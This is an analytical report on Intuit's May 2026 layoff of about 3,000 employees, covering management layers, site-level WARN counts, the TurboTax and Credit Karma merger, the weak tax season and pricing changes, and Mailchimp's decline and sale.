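# Intuit's May 2026 layoff of 17% of its staff

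## Intuit's business, its 2024 layoff and the announcement of May 2026

Intuit is an American software company whose four main brands are TurboTax (tax), QuickBooks (accounting), Credit Karma (personal finance) and Mailchimp (marketing). On 20 May 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 17% of its full-time workforce, roughly 3,000 people, in its second large layoff in two years. Much of the press described the cut as a move to refocus on artificial intelligence, but Intuit's leaders denied that AI was the cause.

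### Products and customers

Intuit began in California in 1984, went public in 1993 and has its headquarters in Mountain View. In a November 2025 update to its annual report, Intuit (2025) said it served about 100 million consumers, businesses and accountants. Only about 8% of its revenue comes from sales outside the United States.

Taxpayers in the United States and Canada buy TurboTax to prepare and file their income tax returns. With do-it-yourself (DIY) tax, the customer completes the return alone using the software. With assisted tax, which Intuit sells as TurboTax Live, a human expert gives advice or, in the "Full Service" version, prepares the whole return. Assisted tax costs the customer more, and it also costs Intuit more because the company has to pay the experts. Intuit credited TurboTax's growth in fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 partly to customers buying higher-priced services such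 as TurboTax Live.

QuickBooks is accounting software that businesses mostly pay for by subscription. Small firms use it to track income and expenses, send invoices and pay bills, and can add payroll, card payments, a bank account or a loan. Intuit has also been trying to sell to what it calls the mid-market, larger businesses that have outgrown the small-firm versions of QuickBooks. It offers them QuickBooks Online Advanced and a newer product, Intuit Enterprise Suite, which can, for example, keep the accounts of a company made up of several legal entities.

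Credit Karma shows its members their credit scores and reports, and recommends credit cards, loans and insurance. Members do not pay for the scores; Credit Karma earns its money from the lenders and insurers whose products it recommends. Mailchimp sells email and other marketing tools to small and mid-market businesses. Intuit agreed in November 2026 to sell Mailchimp to the technology firm Bending Spoons, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Intuit Reports First-Quarter Results and Enters Agreement to Sell Mailchimp* (2026).

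Intuit's fiscal year ends on 31 July, so fiscal 2026 ran from August 2025 to July 2026. In fiscal 2025 the company had revenue of $18.8 billion and net income of $3.9 billion. Business products, including Mailchimp, brought in 59% of this revenue, and consumer tax products, professional tax products and Credit Karma brought in the other 41%. Revenue passed $20 billion for the first time in fiscal 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

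Intuit makes most of its tax sales between November and April, which raises its revenue in the quarters ending on 31 January and 30 April. The results it publishes each May are therefore the first to cover a whole American tax season. Intuit announced the 2026 layoff on the day it published that May's results.

### The strategy of 2019

In 2019 Intuit, which had thought of itself as a tax and accounting platform, said it would become an "AI-driven expert platform", a phrase it still uses. It planned to combine the financial data customers already kept with Intuit, AI that works on that data, and a network of human tax and bookkeeping experts.

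Intuit's software generally handles routine work, such as sorting a firm's transactions, and alerts customers to things they should know, such as a coming cash shortage. When a decision needs judgement, or a customer would rather hand over the whole job, Intuit connects the customer to a human expert who also uses AI tools. Intuit calls the result a "done-for-you" experience. In fiscal 2025 the company added AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The agents in Intuit Enterprise Suite cover accounting, payments, finance and project management.

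Intuit adopted the strategy three years before ChatGPT appeared and five years before the first of its two large layoffs. It kept the strategy after the second layoff, and in its August 2026 results Intuit (2026) again described its aim as winning "as an AI-driven expert platform". A mention of AI in an Intuit memo is therefore weak evidence on its own that the company has changed course.

### The layoff of July 2024

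On 10 July 2024 Sasan Goodarzi, Intuit's chief executive, told employees by email that the company would lay off about 1,800 of them, or 10% of the workforce. Estrada (2024) reported in *Intuit is laying off 1,800 employees*, published by Fortune, that 1,050 of them had, by Intuit's account, fallen short of expectations in a formal performance review. The company was also eliminating more than 300 roles to "streamline work" and closing its sites in Boise, Idaho, and Edmonton, Canada, where more than 250 people worked, though some would move to other offices. It planned to cut the number of executives by about 10% and move 80 technology roles to cities where its engineering teams were growing, including Atlanta, Bangalore and Toronto.

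Goodarzi presented the cuts as a way to replace staff, writing, "We do not do layoffs to cut costs". Intuit planned to hire about 1,800 people, mainly in engineering, product and customer-facing jobs such as sales, and expected total headcount to grow in fiscal 2025.

The figures only partly support Goodarzi's account. Stock Analysis' *Intuit Inc. (VIE:INTU)* (2026) lists 18,800 employees on 31 July 2024 and 18,200 a year later, a fall of 600 in a year for which Intuit had forecast growth. But the laid-off American employees stayed until 9 September 2024, so the first count probably still included most of the 1,800. If so, Intuit had about 17,000 employees without them and added about 1,200 by July 2025, replacing around two-thirds of those it had laid off. Its spending on staff also rose in fiscal 2025, which looks more like the reshuffle Goodarzi described than a cost-saving measure.

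The chief executive's 2024 email opened with "the era of AI" and warned that companies unprepared for it "will fall behind and, over time, will no longer exist", according to ABC News' *Tax preparation company Intuit to lay off 1,800*. Intuit planned to put the money saved by the layoff into generative AI, including an assistant called Intuit Assist, and into moving customers' money, serving mid-market businesses and growing abroad. When Intuit cut staff again in 2026, reporters could therefore point to a recent layoff that the same chief executive had himself tied to AI.

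### 20 May 2026

The second layoff also started with an email, *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*, in which Goodarzi (2026) told employees that Intuit was reducing its full-time workforce by about 17% that day. Anyone losing a job would receive a calendar invitation titled "Discussion about leaving Intuit" by 9 a.m. Pacific time and would hear the details from a leader in their part of the company.

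Reuters obtained the memo, and Singh and Singh reported in *Intuit to cut 17% of global jobs to streamline operations, memo shows* that the company was laying off about 3,000 people to streamline its operations and sharpen its focus on key bets "including its AI efforts". They wrote that the shares were down nearly 5% in morning trading. Noon in New York is 9 a.m. in California, so the report may well have been public before the last invitations went out. Singh and Singh also cited Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks layoffs in the technology industry, which had already counted more than 111,000 job cuts for 2026, against some 124,600 in the whole of 2025.

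Intuit published the memo on its blog at 1 p.m. Pacific time, when regular trading closes in New York. On the same day it released its quarterly results and filed a Form 8-K, which US public companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Intuit attached the results and Goodarzi's email to the filing.

Goodarzi listed five changes in the memo:

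- fewer layers of management, so that teams close to customers could make decisions faster;
- fewer "coordination heavy" roles, meaning jobs that mainly connect other teams;
- teams gathered in a smaller number of hubs, with the closure of the offices in Reno, Nevada, and Woodland Hills, California;
- an end to duplicate jobs at TurboTax and Credit Karma, whose integration he called largely complete;
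- less investment in some areas, including Mailchimp, and a streamlining of parts of the engineering and product organisations.

He wrote that the layoff was meant to make Intuit a "faster, leaner, and more focused company" and to put more resources into three priorities, which Intuit calls its Big Bets. The first is to have its AI platform do more of the customer's work. The second is to be the place where consumers and businesses keep, move and borrow money. The third is to win mid-market businesses and the accounting firms that serve them.

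The memo includes AI in the first Big Bet but in none of the five changes. Goodarzi did not write that software had taken over the departing employees' work, or that Intuit needed their salaries to pay for AI. Reuters' wording was accurate, since the AI platform is one of the priorities the cut was supposed to serve, but a reader could easily infer a closer connection between AI and the layoff than Goodarzi had made.

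Intuit had already listed AI, customers' money and the mid-market as priorities in July 2024, and it named much the same three areas in its report for fiscal 2025. But the two layoffs differed. In 2024 Intuit blamed the performance of more than half of those who left, whereas in 2026 Goodarzi wrote that the decisions reflected the company's changing structure, "not the individuals in these roles". He also promised in 2024 to create about as many jobs as he was cutting. The 2026 memo contains no hiring target and does not repeat the claim that Intuit does not lay people off to save money.

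Intuit had enough money to meet its payroll without the layoff. In the results release, Intuit (2026) raised its revenue forecast for the year and reported $6.8 billion in cash and investments against $6.2 billion of debt. It spent $1.6 billion buying back its own shares during the quarter, and the board had approved up to $8 billion more. It also declared a quarterly dividend 15% higher than a year earlier.

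### How many people, and at what cost

Neither in the memo nor in the filing did Intuit give a number of people. It gave only the percentage. The figure of "about 3,000" comes from applying that percentage to the last official headcount, the 18,200 employees in seven countries whom Intuit reported for 31 July 2025:

0.17 × 18,200 = 3,094

The percentage and the headcount are both slightly uncertain. Intuit wrote "approximately 17%", which could mean anything from 16.5% to 17.5%, or about 3,000 to 3,190 people at that headcount. The headcount was almost ten months old by May 2026, and the company had probably grown since. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Intuit have?*, an outside estimate by a workforce data firm, gives 18,901 employees for the second quarter of 2026, up 6.6% in a year, and 17% of that is 3,213. But Revelio's estimates for mid-2025 are a few hundred below Intuit's own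 count. If Intuit's count grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 19,400 by May, and the layoff would have been about 3,300 people. Morningstar's *Intuit Inc*, a company profile, gives an undated figure of 18,600 employees, which would make the layoff about 3,160.

"About 3,000" is therefore a reasonable round number, though it is more likely to be too low than too high. A 17% cut from the official headcount of 18,200 would leave about 15,100 people, fewer than the 17,300 Intuit employed in July 2022 but more than the 13,500 it employed in July 2021.

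In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Intuit estimated a restructuring charge, the one-time cost of a reorganisation, of $300 million to $340 million. Most of this would be cash for severance pay and employee benefits. Severance in the United States started at 16 weeks of base pay. Spread over 3,094 people, the total charge comes to between $97,000 and $110,000 each. The final figure could be higher or lower than the estimate. In 2024 Intuit expected to spend $250 million to $260 million, and the final cost was $238 million.

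Intuit expected to record most of the charge in the quarter ending on 31 July 2026. The departing American employees' last day of work was also 31 July. Intuit expected to complete nearly all of the plan by the end of the following quarter, on 31 October. The timetable depended on local law, since some countries require employers to consult their staff before dismissing them.

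## The management layers, coordinating roles and offices that were cut

Two of the five changes in Goodarzi's memo were to have fewer layers of management and fewer coordinating jobs, which he argued had made Intuit slow. Intuit closed offices on the related idea that people work faster when they sit near one another. Intuit did not say how many of the roughly 3,000 jobs it cut for each reason, but legal notices in California and Nevada show where about a third of them were.

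### Why Intuit wanted fewer layers

A company of 18,200 people needs several levels of managers between its chief executive and the employees who write software or deal with customers. Goodarzi wrote that parts of Intuit had so many levels that they "slowed the flow of information". Questions going up and answers coming down can be delayed at each level.

Companies then create jobs to deal with these delays. Suppose a QuickBooks team wants to change how customers pay an invoice and needs the agreement of the payments team, the lending team and two managers above each. Someone has to arrange the meetings, record who has agreed and keep everyone to a schedule. If enough projects need this, a company will hire people to do little else. These are the "coordination heavy" roles that Goodarzi wrote had been necessary "to manage the complexity".

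Goodarzi told analysts on a call that afternoon that cutting management layers had led Intuit to cut coordinating roles as well (Insider Monkey, *Intuit Inc. (NASDAQ:INTU) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He wanted decisions to pass to the "frontline folks that are the builders", meaning roughly the people who make the products.

Goodarzi told the analysts that Intuit had spent the past year studying what got in its employees' way, besides their tools. This fits his habit of asking every year whether he would choose the company's present system if it were his first day in the job, which he described in Semafor's *Why Intuit’s CEO thinks the market’s wrong on AI*. Semafor noted that this questioning can keep an organisation in permanent upheaval, a risk Goodarzi accepts.

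### What removing a layer changes

In *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure* (Estrada, 2026), chief financial officer Sandeep Aujla compared the company Intuit wants to be with a start-up, saying that entrepreneurial companies tend to have fewer layers of management. But start-ups have few layers mainly because they have few people. If every manager has six direct reports, a company of 40 people needs three levels, counting the chief executive, and a company of 18,200 needs seven. A company of 15,100, roughly Intuit's size after the 17% cut, still needs seven, so Intuit also has to give each manager more direct reports if it wants to remove a layer.

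A rough calculation shows what this involves. Everyone except the chief executive has one manager, so with six reports each, a company of Intuit's size needs:

18,199 ÷ 6 ≈ 3,033 managers

The other 15,167 employees manage nobody. If each manager had eight reports, those employees would need only about 2,167 managers, in six levels instead of seven. The company would lose one layer and some 870 management jobs, equal to 28% of Intuit's layoff, and each remaining manager would have a third more people to look after. No real company is this regular, and Intuit has not given its own figures, so the calculation only indicates the scale.

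Cutting management layers speeds a company up only if the remaining managers delegate some of their decisions. If they still approve everything, eight people will be waiting for an answer instead of six. Goodarzi promised that teams closer to the customer would make more decisions, but the memo describes no change in who can approve what.

Having fewer management layers also may not mean that Intuit needs fewer coordinators, because the hierarchy creates only some of the need for coordination and the work creates some as well. TurboTax has to be ready for the tax season however many managers Intuit has, and a change to a shared payment system affects every product that uses it. Constellation Research's *Intuit plots AI agent expansion in August with consumption model* reported that Intuit's units needed less coordination now that its brands operated on one platform. A single platform means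 fewer handovers between separate systems, but more teams then depend on the same software and have to agree on changes to it.

Aujla told Estrada that the coordinators' work was valuable but increasingly redundant in a flatter organisation. He said he wanted more "principal-to-principal" discussion, in which the people responsible for a piece of work settle matters directly. Engineers and product leaders then take on some of the coordinating, and the time engineers spend on it offsets part of what Intuit saves on the coordinators' salaries.

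Intuit's own record is another reason for caution. Fortune (2024) reported that the company planned to cut 10% of its executives, from directors to executive vice-presidents, and gave some executives wider responsibilities. Less than two years later, Goodarzi concluded that the company had too many layers. The 2024 cut may have thinned out the layers without removing them, and new ones may have formed since. The 2026 memo does not mention the earlier cut.

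It also does not state how many layers Intuit had before the layoff or would have afterwards. Goodarzi gave no measure of speed that outsiders could check, such as the time from a decision to a product's release. In Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), delivered in August, he said the company was "executing with greater speed". The fiscal year he was reporting on ended only ten weeks after the layoff, too soon for its results to show whether the new structure worked.

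Intuit aimed to save money as well as to decide faster. Aujla told analysts that most of the savings would go to profit, which he described as a difference from 2024. Either aim could lead a company to cut much the same management jobs, so the choice of jobs cannot show which mattered more.

### The roles

On the call, Goodarzi gave four examples of coordinating roles: project management offices, business operations, designers, and product managers, who decide what a product should do. The first two fit the description well, since project management offices track schedules and progress across teams, and business operations typically handles a division's planning and internal processes.

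He gave a separate reason for cutting product managers and designers, saying Intuit had more of them than it needed because software could now be built so fast. That reason has little to do with management layers, but it bears on whether AI caused the cuts, since AI coding tools are an obvious source of the extra speed. The two jobs are also poorly described as coordinating roles. Product managers spend much of the day getting other people to agree, but they also choose what the company will make, and designers produce something that customers see and use.

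Engineers also lost jobs, but Goodarzi tied the streamlining of engineering to the three Big Bets. That was a choice about which products to fund, separate from the argument for cutting management layers. He did not name the engineering teams affected.

HRD America's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* also lists customer support, marketing and administration among the functions cut, and reports cuts in several countries. Goodarzi did not name these functions in the memo, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the roles that he and Aujla identified. Meanwhile, Goodarzi told analysts that Intuit was expanding its direct sales team, which sells to mid-market businesses, by about 30%.

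The press differed over the main target. The Stack's *Not about AI* attributed the layoff to too many middle managers, while SiliconANGLE (2026) said it focused on coordinating roles. Aujla told Estrada that Intuit had looked "across all layers, not just middle management". Such a review could still have led to most of the cuts being in middle management, and Estrada's article doesn't break them down by seniority.

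Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick asked on the call how much of the restructuring came from AI efficiencies and how much from shrinking Mailchimp. Goodarzi denied that AI was the reason and listed much the same causes as in the memo. Neither he nor Aujla gave a figure for any of them in reply.

### Reno, Woodland Hills and the hubs

Goodarzi wrote that Intuit was "winding down" its offices in Reno and in Woodland Hills, a district of Los Angeles, and reducing its presence in other locations. He did not name those locations or the hubs where teams were to gather. The hubs may include the cities to which Intuit moved technology roles in 2024, which Fortune listed as Atlanta, Bangalore, New York, Tel Aviv and Toronto.

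When Intuit closed its Edmonton office in 2024, 106 people lost their jobs and a few were offered roles elsewhere in the company, according to Daily Hive's *Intuit shuts down Edmonton office after cutting 1,800 jobs company-wide* (2024). Intuit said at the time that it was investing more in its Toronto office.

In 2026 Intuit was more cautious with the SEC than with its staff. The main text of its 8-K said the company "is considering the closure of certain of its sites" and named none, but the staff memo attached to the same filing was definite about closing the Reno and Woodland Hills offices. Both could be true if Intuit had decided on those two offices and was still considering others, which would fit Goodarzi's remark about other locations. The 8-K's wording may also just reflect legal caution.

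Reporters treated the two office closures as settled. 2 News, a Reno television station, reported that Intuit was winding down its Reno office, and Christopher (2026) wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Intuit* that both offices would close.

### Job losses by site

The best evidence of where Intuit cut jobs comes from WARN notices. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large American employers to give affected employees and state and local officials 60 days' notice of a site closure or mass layoff.

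Lara Strauss, a senior vice-president in Intuit's human resources department, notified Nevada officials on 20 May that the company would lay off 162 employees from its Reno office, starting on 31 July (Strauss, 2026, *WARN Notice of Reduction in Force*). She wrote that the job losses were permanent and that no union represented the staff. The 162 included remote employees, so some may have lived far from Reno.

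The letter contains no job titles and does not mention an office closure. Federal rules allow a short notice like this if the employer keeps the remaining details, including job titles and the number of people in each, on site for officials to consult. Strauss wrote that Intuit was keeping the required information, so a list of the Reno jobs by title should exist.

LayoffTracker, a private website that collects WARN notices, lists 910 job losses across four Intuit sites in California. A second tracker, LayoffCheck's *Intuit Layoffs*, has the same counts for Mountain View, San Diego and Woodland Hills. It labels the notices for both Woodland Hills and Intuit's Mountain View headquarters "Layoff Permanent", so the label does not show that the Woodland Hills site is closing. The table below compares the counts with the estimated total of 3,094 jobs.

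| Site | Employees | Share of the layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California | 493 | 15.9% |
| San Diego, California | 277 | 9.0% |
| Reno, Nevada | 162 | 5.2% |
| Woodland Hills, California | 90 | 2.9% |
| San Francisco, California | 50 | 1.6% |
| Total | 1,072 | 34.6% |

The two offices that Intuit was winding down accounted for 252 of the jobs cut, or about 8% of the layoff. Mountain View and San Diego, which Goodarzi did not list for closure, lost 770 jobs between them. Most of the cuts were therefore at locations that Intuit kept open.

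Intuit also cut jobs in San Diego in 2024, when it told ABC 10News that it was laying off 215 people there (*Tax products company Intuit laying off 10% of workforce*). The number was higher in 2026, but the city's share of the whole layoff fell from about 12% to 9%.

About 2,000 job losses do not appear in these five notices. Some were abroad, since Goodarzi promised employees outside the United States severance packages based on local requirements. Others may have been at American offices where the law required no notice. At a site that stays open, the federal act generally applies only if the employer lays off at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up a third or more of the staff. California's stricter law applies to layoffs of 50 or more people, whatever their share of the staff, and the San Francisco count is exactly 50. In a state without such a law, Intuit could have laid off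 200 people from an office of 1,000 without filing a notice. The California notices cover 29% of the layoff, but this does not prove that the cuts were heavier there than elsewhere.

Neither the memo nor the main text of the 8-K contains a count of the cuts by country, site, job title or seniority, so nobody outside Intuit can work out how many of the 3,000 were managers. That figure would best show how far the company removed layers.

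## The merger of TurboTax and Credit Karma and the weak tax season

Another of the five changes in Goodarzi's memo was to end duplicate jobs at TurboTax and Credit Karma, which Intuit had been merging into one consumer business. On the day of the layoff, Intuit reported a disappointing tax season for TurboTax. An analyst asked whether the layoff and the tax season were connected, and Goodarzi said they were not.

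### Why Intuit joined the two businesses

TurboTax has paying customers and a detailed record of their income, but most use it only once a year, when they file their tax returns. Credit Karma's members do not pay to check their credit scores, but they can do so all year round, which gives them a reason to come back.

Intuit bought Credit Karma in 2020. In November 2025 it presented Credit Karma and TurboTax as a single "Consumer Platform" for credit, debt, savings and tax, backed by 13,000 human experts, according to Bramwell's *Intuit Unveils Consumer Platform, Incorporates Agentic AI Across Credit Karma and TurboTax*. Intuit hoped that TurboTax customers would also use it for loans and bank accounts, and that Credit Karma customers would file their taxes with it.

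In the 2026 tax season, Credit Karma members could start a tax return in the Credit Karma app, which filled in some of it from information Intuit already held. They then continued in TurboTax and could switch between the two apps. Customer Experience Dive reported that members with simple taxes could have up to 80% of the work done before they reached TurboTax, but Intuit gave no average. After filing, members could have their refund paid early into a Credit Karma account, where Intuit could suggest ways to use it.

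To offer this, Intuit had to connect two businesses that had developed separately. Companies doing this often have two teams with similar work, such as marketing to consumers or checking customers' identities, and they usually need both until the new system is running. Goodarzi told analysts that Intuit was "concluding all of the integration work" and had found "a lot of duplication", according to Insider Monkey's transcript. He named duplicate roles as the third main cause of the layoff, after management layers and coordinating jobs. He did not say how many roles were duplicates or what the employees in them did.

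### The evidence for the merger

In Intuit's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), Goodarzi supported the merger with two main figures. Intuit earned about 30% more from each customer who used both TurboTax and Credit Karma than from each who used only TurboTax. The number of people who started their tax return in Credit Karma was growing by 54%. He said this was "up 25 points", which probably means the number had grown by 29% the year before.

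The 30% figure compares two groups of customers who may differ in other ways. People who borrow more or have more complicated finances are more likely to use both products, and might have spent more with Intuit anyway. A better test would follow the same customers before and after they started using the second product, but Goodarzi didn't give that comparison.

In August he said that customers of both products brought in about twice as much revenue as customers of only one. But this time the comparison group included Credit Karma members who never file with TurboTax. If a TurboTax-only customer brings in $100 and a customer of both brings in $130, the August figure would be true as long as the average single-product customer brings in $65. The change from 30% more to twice as much therefore does not show that the merger was working better by August.

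Credit Karma's *Limited-time offer powered by TurboTax* promised free federal and state filing to people who prepared their own returns in its mobile app by 28 February 2026, provided they had not used TurboTax the year before. Some of the 54% growth may have come from these customers, who paid nothing to file. Even with the extra filers from Credit Karma, the number of returns filed with TurboTax fell by 2% in fiscal 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026).

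Credit Karma's revenue rose 15% in the quarter ending on 30 April. Intuit attributed nine points of this growth to personal loans, five to car insurance and one to home loans. Tax data may have helped Credit Karma match members with these products, but Intuit did not measure how much.

The evidence is stronger for one part of the plan, earning money from refunds. More than 35% of TurboTax customers used an Intuit service to get their refund faster. By the end of the season, Intuit had paid out over $29 billion through these services, 79% more than the year before.

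### The 2026 tax season

Intuit had expected the number of American tax returns to grow by about 1% in 2026. By May it expected the number to fall by about 0.3%, which meant roughly 2 million fewer returns than it had planned for. Goodarzi called this the largest contraction since the tax season after the Covid pandemic.

The smaller market explains only a little of TurboTax's trouble. Goodarzi told analysts that the missing returns came from people who file on paper, and that the number of electronic returns would rise by 1%. TurboTax Online customers file electronically, so their number would also have grown by about 1% if TurboTax had kept its share. Intuit instead expected to have about 2% fewer TurboTax Online customers and to lose about one percentage point of its share of electronic returns.

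"We lost on price," Goodarzi said of the most price-sensitive do-it-yourself customers earning less than $50,000 a year. Aujla stressed that these were only some of the customers in that income group, and that millions of others used TurboTax happily, many with an expert's help. Goodarzi also denied that AI had anything to do with the losses, saying the customers had gone to cheaper competitors, even where the product was "far worse".

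Intuit expected its number of paying customers to rise by 2% and its average revenue per customer to rise by 11%, while the number who paid nothing fell from about 8 million to about 7 million. Goodarzi said most of the people he wanted to win back were paying another company, so they were not simply looking for free software. A person who files free with TurboTax one year may be charged the next and switch to a cheaper competitor.

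Intuit cut its forecast of TurboTax's fiscal 2026 revenue from $5.305–5.330 billion to $5.277–5.282 billion, lowering the midpoint by $38 million, or 0.7%. But it raised its growth forecast for the whole consumer business to about 10% because it expected Credit Karma to grow by about 19%. The TurboTax cut was small, but Morgan Stanley's Keith Weiss opened the analysts' questions by asking about the "disappointment" in tax.

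### Growth in assisted tax

TurboTax Live, the assisted service, had a very good season. In May Intuit expected the number of Live customers to grow by 38% and Live revenue by 36%, about twice the company's long-run target of 15–20% a year. It also expected Live to bring in 53% of TurboTax's revenue, up 11 percentage points in a year. The final results were slightly better, with Live revenue up 37%.

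Intuit did not publish a matching figure for the rest of TurboTax, which is mostly DIY, so the figure in the table is an estimate based on the May forecasts. It comes from splitting fiscal 2026 revenue of $5.28 billion using Live's 53% share, then using the growth rates to work back to fiscal 2025.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboTax Live | $2.06 billion | $2.80 billion | +36% |
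| Rest of TurboTax | $2.87 billion | $2.48 billion | −14% |
| Total | $4.93 billion | $5.28 billion | +7% |

The 14% fall could be off by a point or two because the growth rates are rounded, but it is still much larger than the phrase "lost on price" suggests. It is also hard to reconcile with Goodarzi's statement that Intuit expected to keep its share of DIY revenue, unless the whole DIY market shrank or Intuit counts that revenue differently.

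Most of the fall probably came from customers Intuit kept. In August Goodarzi said that more than three-quarters of the customers added to Live had upgraded from DIY. If a customer switches from paying $100 for software to paying $200 for an expert's help, Live gains $200 and DIY loses $100, so Intuit gains $100 overall. The number of Live customers who were entirely new to Intuit grew by only 15%. Goodarzi's May figure of 29% for new Live customers probably included people upgrading from DIY.

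Intuit has good reason to prefer assisted tax. Goodarzi said Americans spend $37 billion a year on it, compared with $5 billion on DIY. Based on the figures above, TurboTax already had about half of the DIY market but less than 8% of the assisted market. Goodarzi argued that people who hire an expert want someone else to take responsibility for their return, and that they will still want this no matter how good the software becomes.

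But Live still depends on DIY for most of its new customers, and a low earner who leaves for a cheaper competitor cannot upgrade to Live a few years later. Intuit expects upgrades to slow in fiscal 2027 and has forecast Live revenue growth in the mid-teens.

### The change in pricing

TurboTax has charged its DIY customers largely according to how complicated their returns are. As an example, Goodarzi said that a person with only a W-2, the form on which an employer reports a year's wages, might file for free, but someone with a W-2 and a charitable donation might have to pay. A small change in a customer's life can therefore lead to an unexpected bill.

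For three or four years Intuit had tried to win low earners with one-time offers, such as free filing in Credit Karma. Goodarzi told analysts that these customers wanted to come back to the same product the next year. A one-time offer doesn't guarantee that they can, so Intuit has to win them again.

He said Intuit would move from "complexity based" to "value-based" prices. Low earners would get a competitive price for the return itself, and Intuit would make its money from other things they chose to buy, such as faster access to a refund. The merger with Credit Karma gives Intuit more to sell them.

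In August Goodarzi said that price had become the main reason customers left TurboTax, and that Intuit would accept less revenue from each DIY customer at first to win and keep more of them. Intuit forecast that TurboTax's revenue would grow by 2–3% in fiscal 2027, down from 7% the year before. If Live grows by 15% and TurboTax as a whole by 2.5%, revenue from the rest of TurboTax will fall by about another 12%.

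The clearest step so far came on 20 October 2026, when Intuit launched Credit Karma Tax, a DIY product separate from TurboTax. Bramwell (2026) called it a re-launch in *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*. A state return costs a flat $15. Federal filing is free and includes every federal form, even those for self-employment, rental income and share sales, which often require a more expensive version of tax software.

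Bacudo (2026) reported in *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* that customers can pay $29 for a support package, which includes help with tax audits, and $39 for a final check by an expert. At these launch prices, a person filing one state return pays $15 with no extras and $83 with both. Customers can also receive a federal refund up to five days early in a Credit Karma checking account, or apply for an advance of up to $4,000 with no interest or loan fee, but they cannot combine the two.

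The $15 charge appears to be aimed at FreeTaxUSA, a competitor that also offers free federal filing but charges $15.99 for a state return. Credit Karma advertised against that charge earlier in the year. Intuit's temporary offer in early 2026 was free, and its permanent price is now 99 cents lower than FreeTaxUSA's.

The new product is risky for Intuit because TurboTax customers with complicated returns could switch to Credit Karma Tax and pay far less. Credit Karma tells users that Intuit can afford the free filing because other customers pay for its premium products, so the plan depends on enough of those customers continuing to pay. The product also leaves Intuit with two DIY tax brands, five months after it cut staff because the businesses overlapped. The brands may share most of their technology, but each still needs its own marketing and prices.

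Nobody can yet tell whether the new prices work, because the main filing season does not start until early 2027. In November 2026, Intuit lowered its forecasts for Credit Karma and the consumer business as a whole, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026).

### Whether the tax results led to the layoff

On the May call, Alex Zukin, an analyst at Wolfe, asked how the layoff would help Intuit deal with the weakness in tax. Goodarzi replied, "I would not connect the workforce reductions at all to the DIY tax." He described them as separate decisions and said Intuit had acted from a position of strength.

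The timing partly supports him. Goodarzi wrote in the memo that the review behind the layoff had taken several months, and Intuit's study of what slowed it down had lasted a year. The main deadline for American tax returns is in mid-April, five weeks before the announcement. A company would struggle to choose some 3,000 jobs to cut in several countries and prepare the legal notices in that time, so Intuit had probably started before it knew the season's final results.

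The figures also fit Goodarzi's account. Intuit lowered its TurboTax forecast by $38 million but raised its revenue forecast for the company as a whole, and it expected the layoff to cost at least $300 million. A $38 million shortfall would be a poor reason for such an expensive reorganisation. Many of the cuts, including those at Mailchimp, had nothing to do with tax. Goodarzi also planned to keep most of the savings as profit and spend the rest on assisted tax, money services and mid-market products, all of which were already growing fast.

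But the "several months" before 20 May include most of the tax season, which starts in January. Intuit can track its own sales weekly, so its leaders could have seen the weakness while they were still deciding how many jobs to cut. The year-long study does not rule this out either, because a company can spend a year looking for what slows it down and choose the size of a layoff only at the end.

Goodarzi also said that the problem with low earners "did not just sneak up on us". An investor alleges in a proposed class action that Intuit hid TurboTax's poor performance while it talked of momentum, according to Law360's *Intuit Hid True Status Of TurboTax Business, Investor Alleges*. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, Intuit's leaders had more time to consider the weak results.

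The strongest evidence against Goodarzi's denial is an answer he gave a few minutes earlier, when Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked about the restructuring. Goodarzi listed the three things that mattered most about where it was going, and one was to "reimagine" DIY tax so that Intuit could win customers earning less than $50,000. He had also told another analyst that investors could be confident in Intuit's growth because of its fast-growing businesses, its new approach to low-income filers and its smaller workforce. He presented the layoff and the repair of DIY tax as parts of one plan.

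By August the layoff and the weak tax season were also connected in Intuit's budget. Aujla said the layoff savings would raise profit margins in fiscal 2027, but that higher spending on product development and on sales and marketing to win new customers would use up part of the savings. Intuit was lowering its DIY prices in the same year, and a smaller payroll made that easier to afford. This does not prove that Intuit cut jobs for that purpose, since it could have found a use for the savings afterward. Goodarzi's claim is believable if he meant that the bad tax season did not set off the layoff, but his own answers contradict the stronger claim that the two had no connection "at all".

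## Mailchimp, cut in May and sold in November

Intuit cut Mailchimp's staff because the business had stopped growing, a reason unrelated to the tax season. Goodarzi wrote in the May memo that Intuit would invest less in Mailchimp, and Aujla argued the same day that the business was still worth more to Intuit than to a buyer. Six months later, Intuit agreed to sell Mailchimp for less than a third of what it had paid.

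### The purchase of 2021

Businesses use Mailchimp to store customers' email addresses, design and send emails, and see who opens them. They can also set up automatic messages, such as a reminder to a shopper who filled an online basket but did not pay. Mailchimp also sells text-message marketing. *Mailchimp sold to Bending Spoons for $3.7B in major Atlanta tech deal* (Sicurella, 2026) reports that Ben Chestnut, Mark Armstrong and Dan Kurzius founded the Atlanta company in 2001 and built it without outside investors.

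Intuit bought Mailchimp on 1 November 2021 for about $12 billion. It paid $5.7 billion in cash and 10.1 million Intuit shares, then worth about $6.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Intuit Agrees to Sell Mailchimp to Bending Spoons for $3.68 Billion* (2026). Sicurella described the purchase as part of an expansion beyond tax and accounting. QuickBooks already recorded what each of a firm's customers had bought, and Mailchimp could use such records to choose whom to email. By owning both, Intuit could in theory help a small firm find customers as well as send them invoices.

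The deal also gave Intuit a large presence in Atlanta. In 2024 it opened an office there with room for at least 1,000 people, which became the base for Mailchimp's staff and other Intuit teams.

### A business that had stopped growing

Aujla told analysts in May that Mailchimp's revenue in the quarter ending 30 April was "down slightly" from a year earlier, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. Intuit was still trying to stop smaller customers from leaving and to attract new ones. He was more positive about text messaging and mid-market customers, but gave no figures for either.

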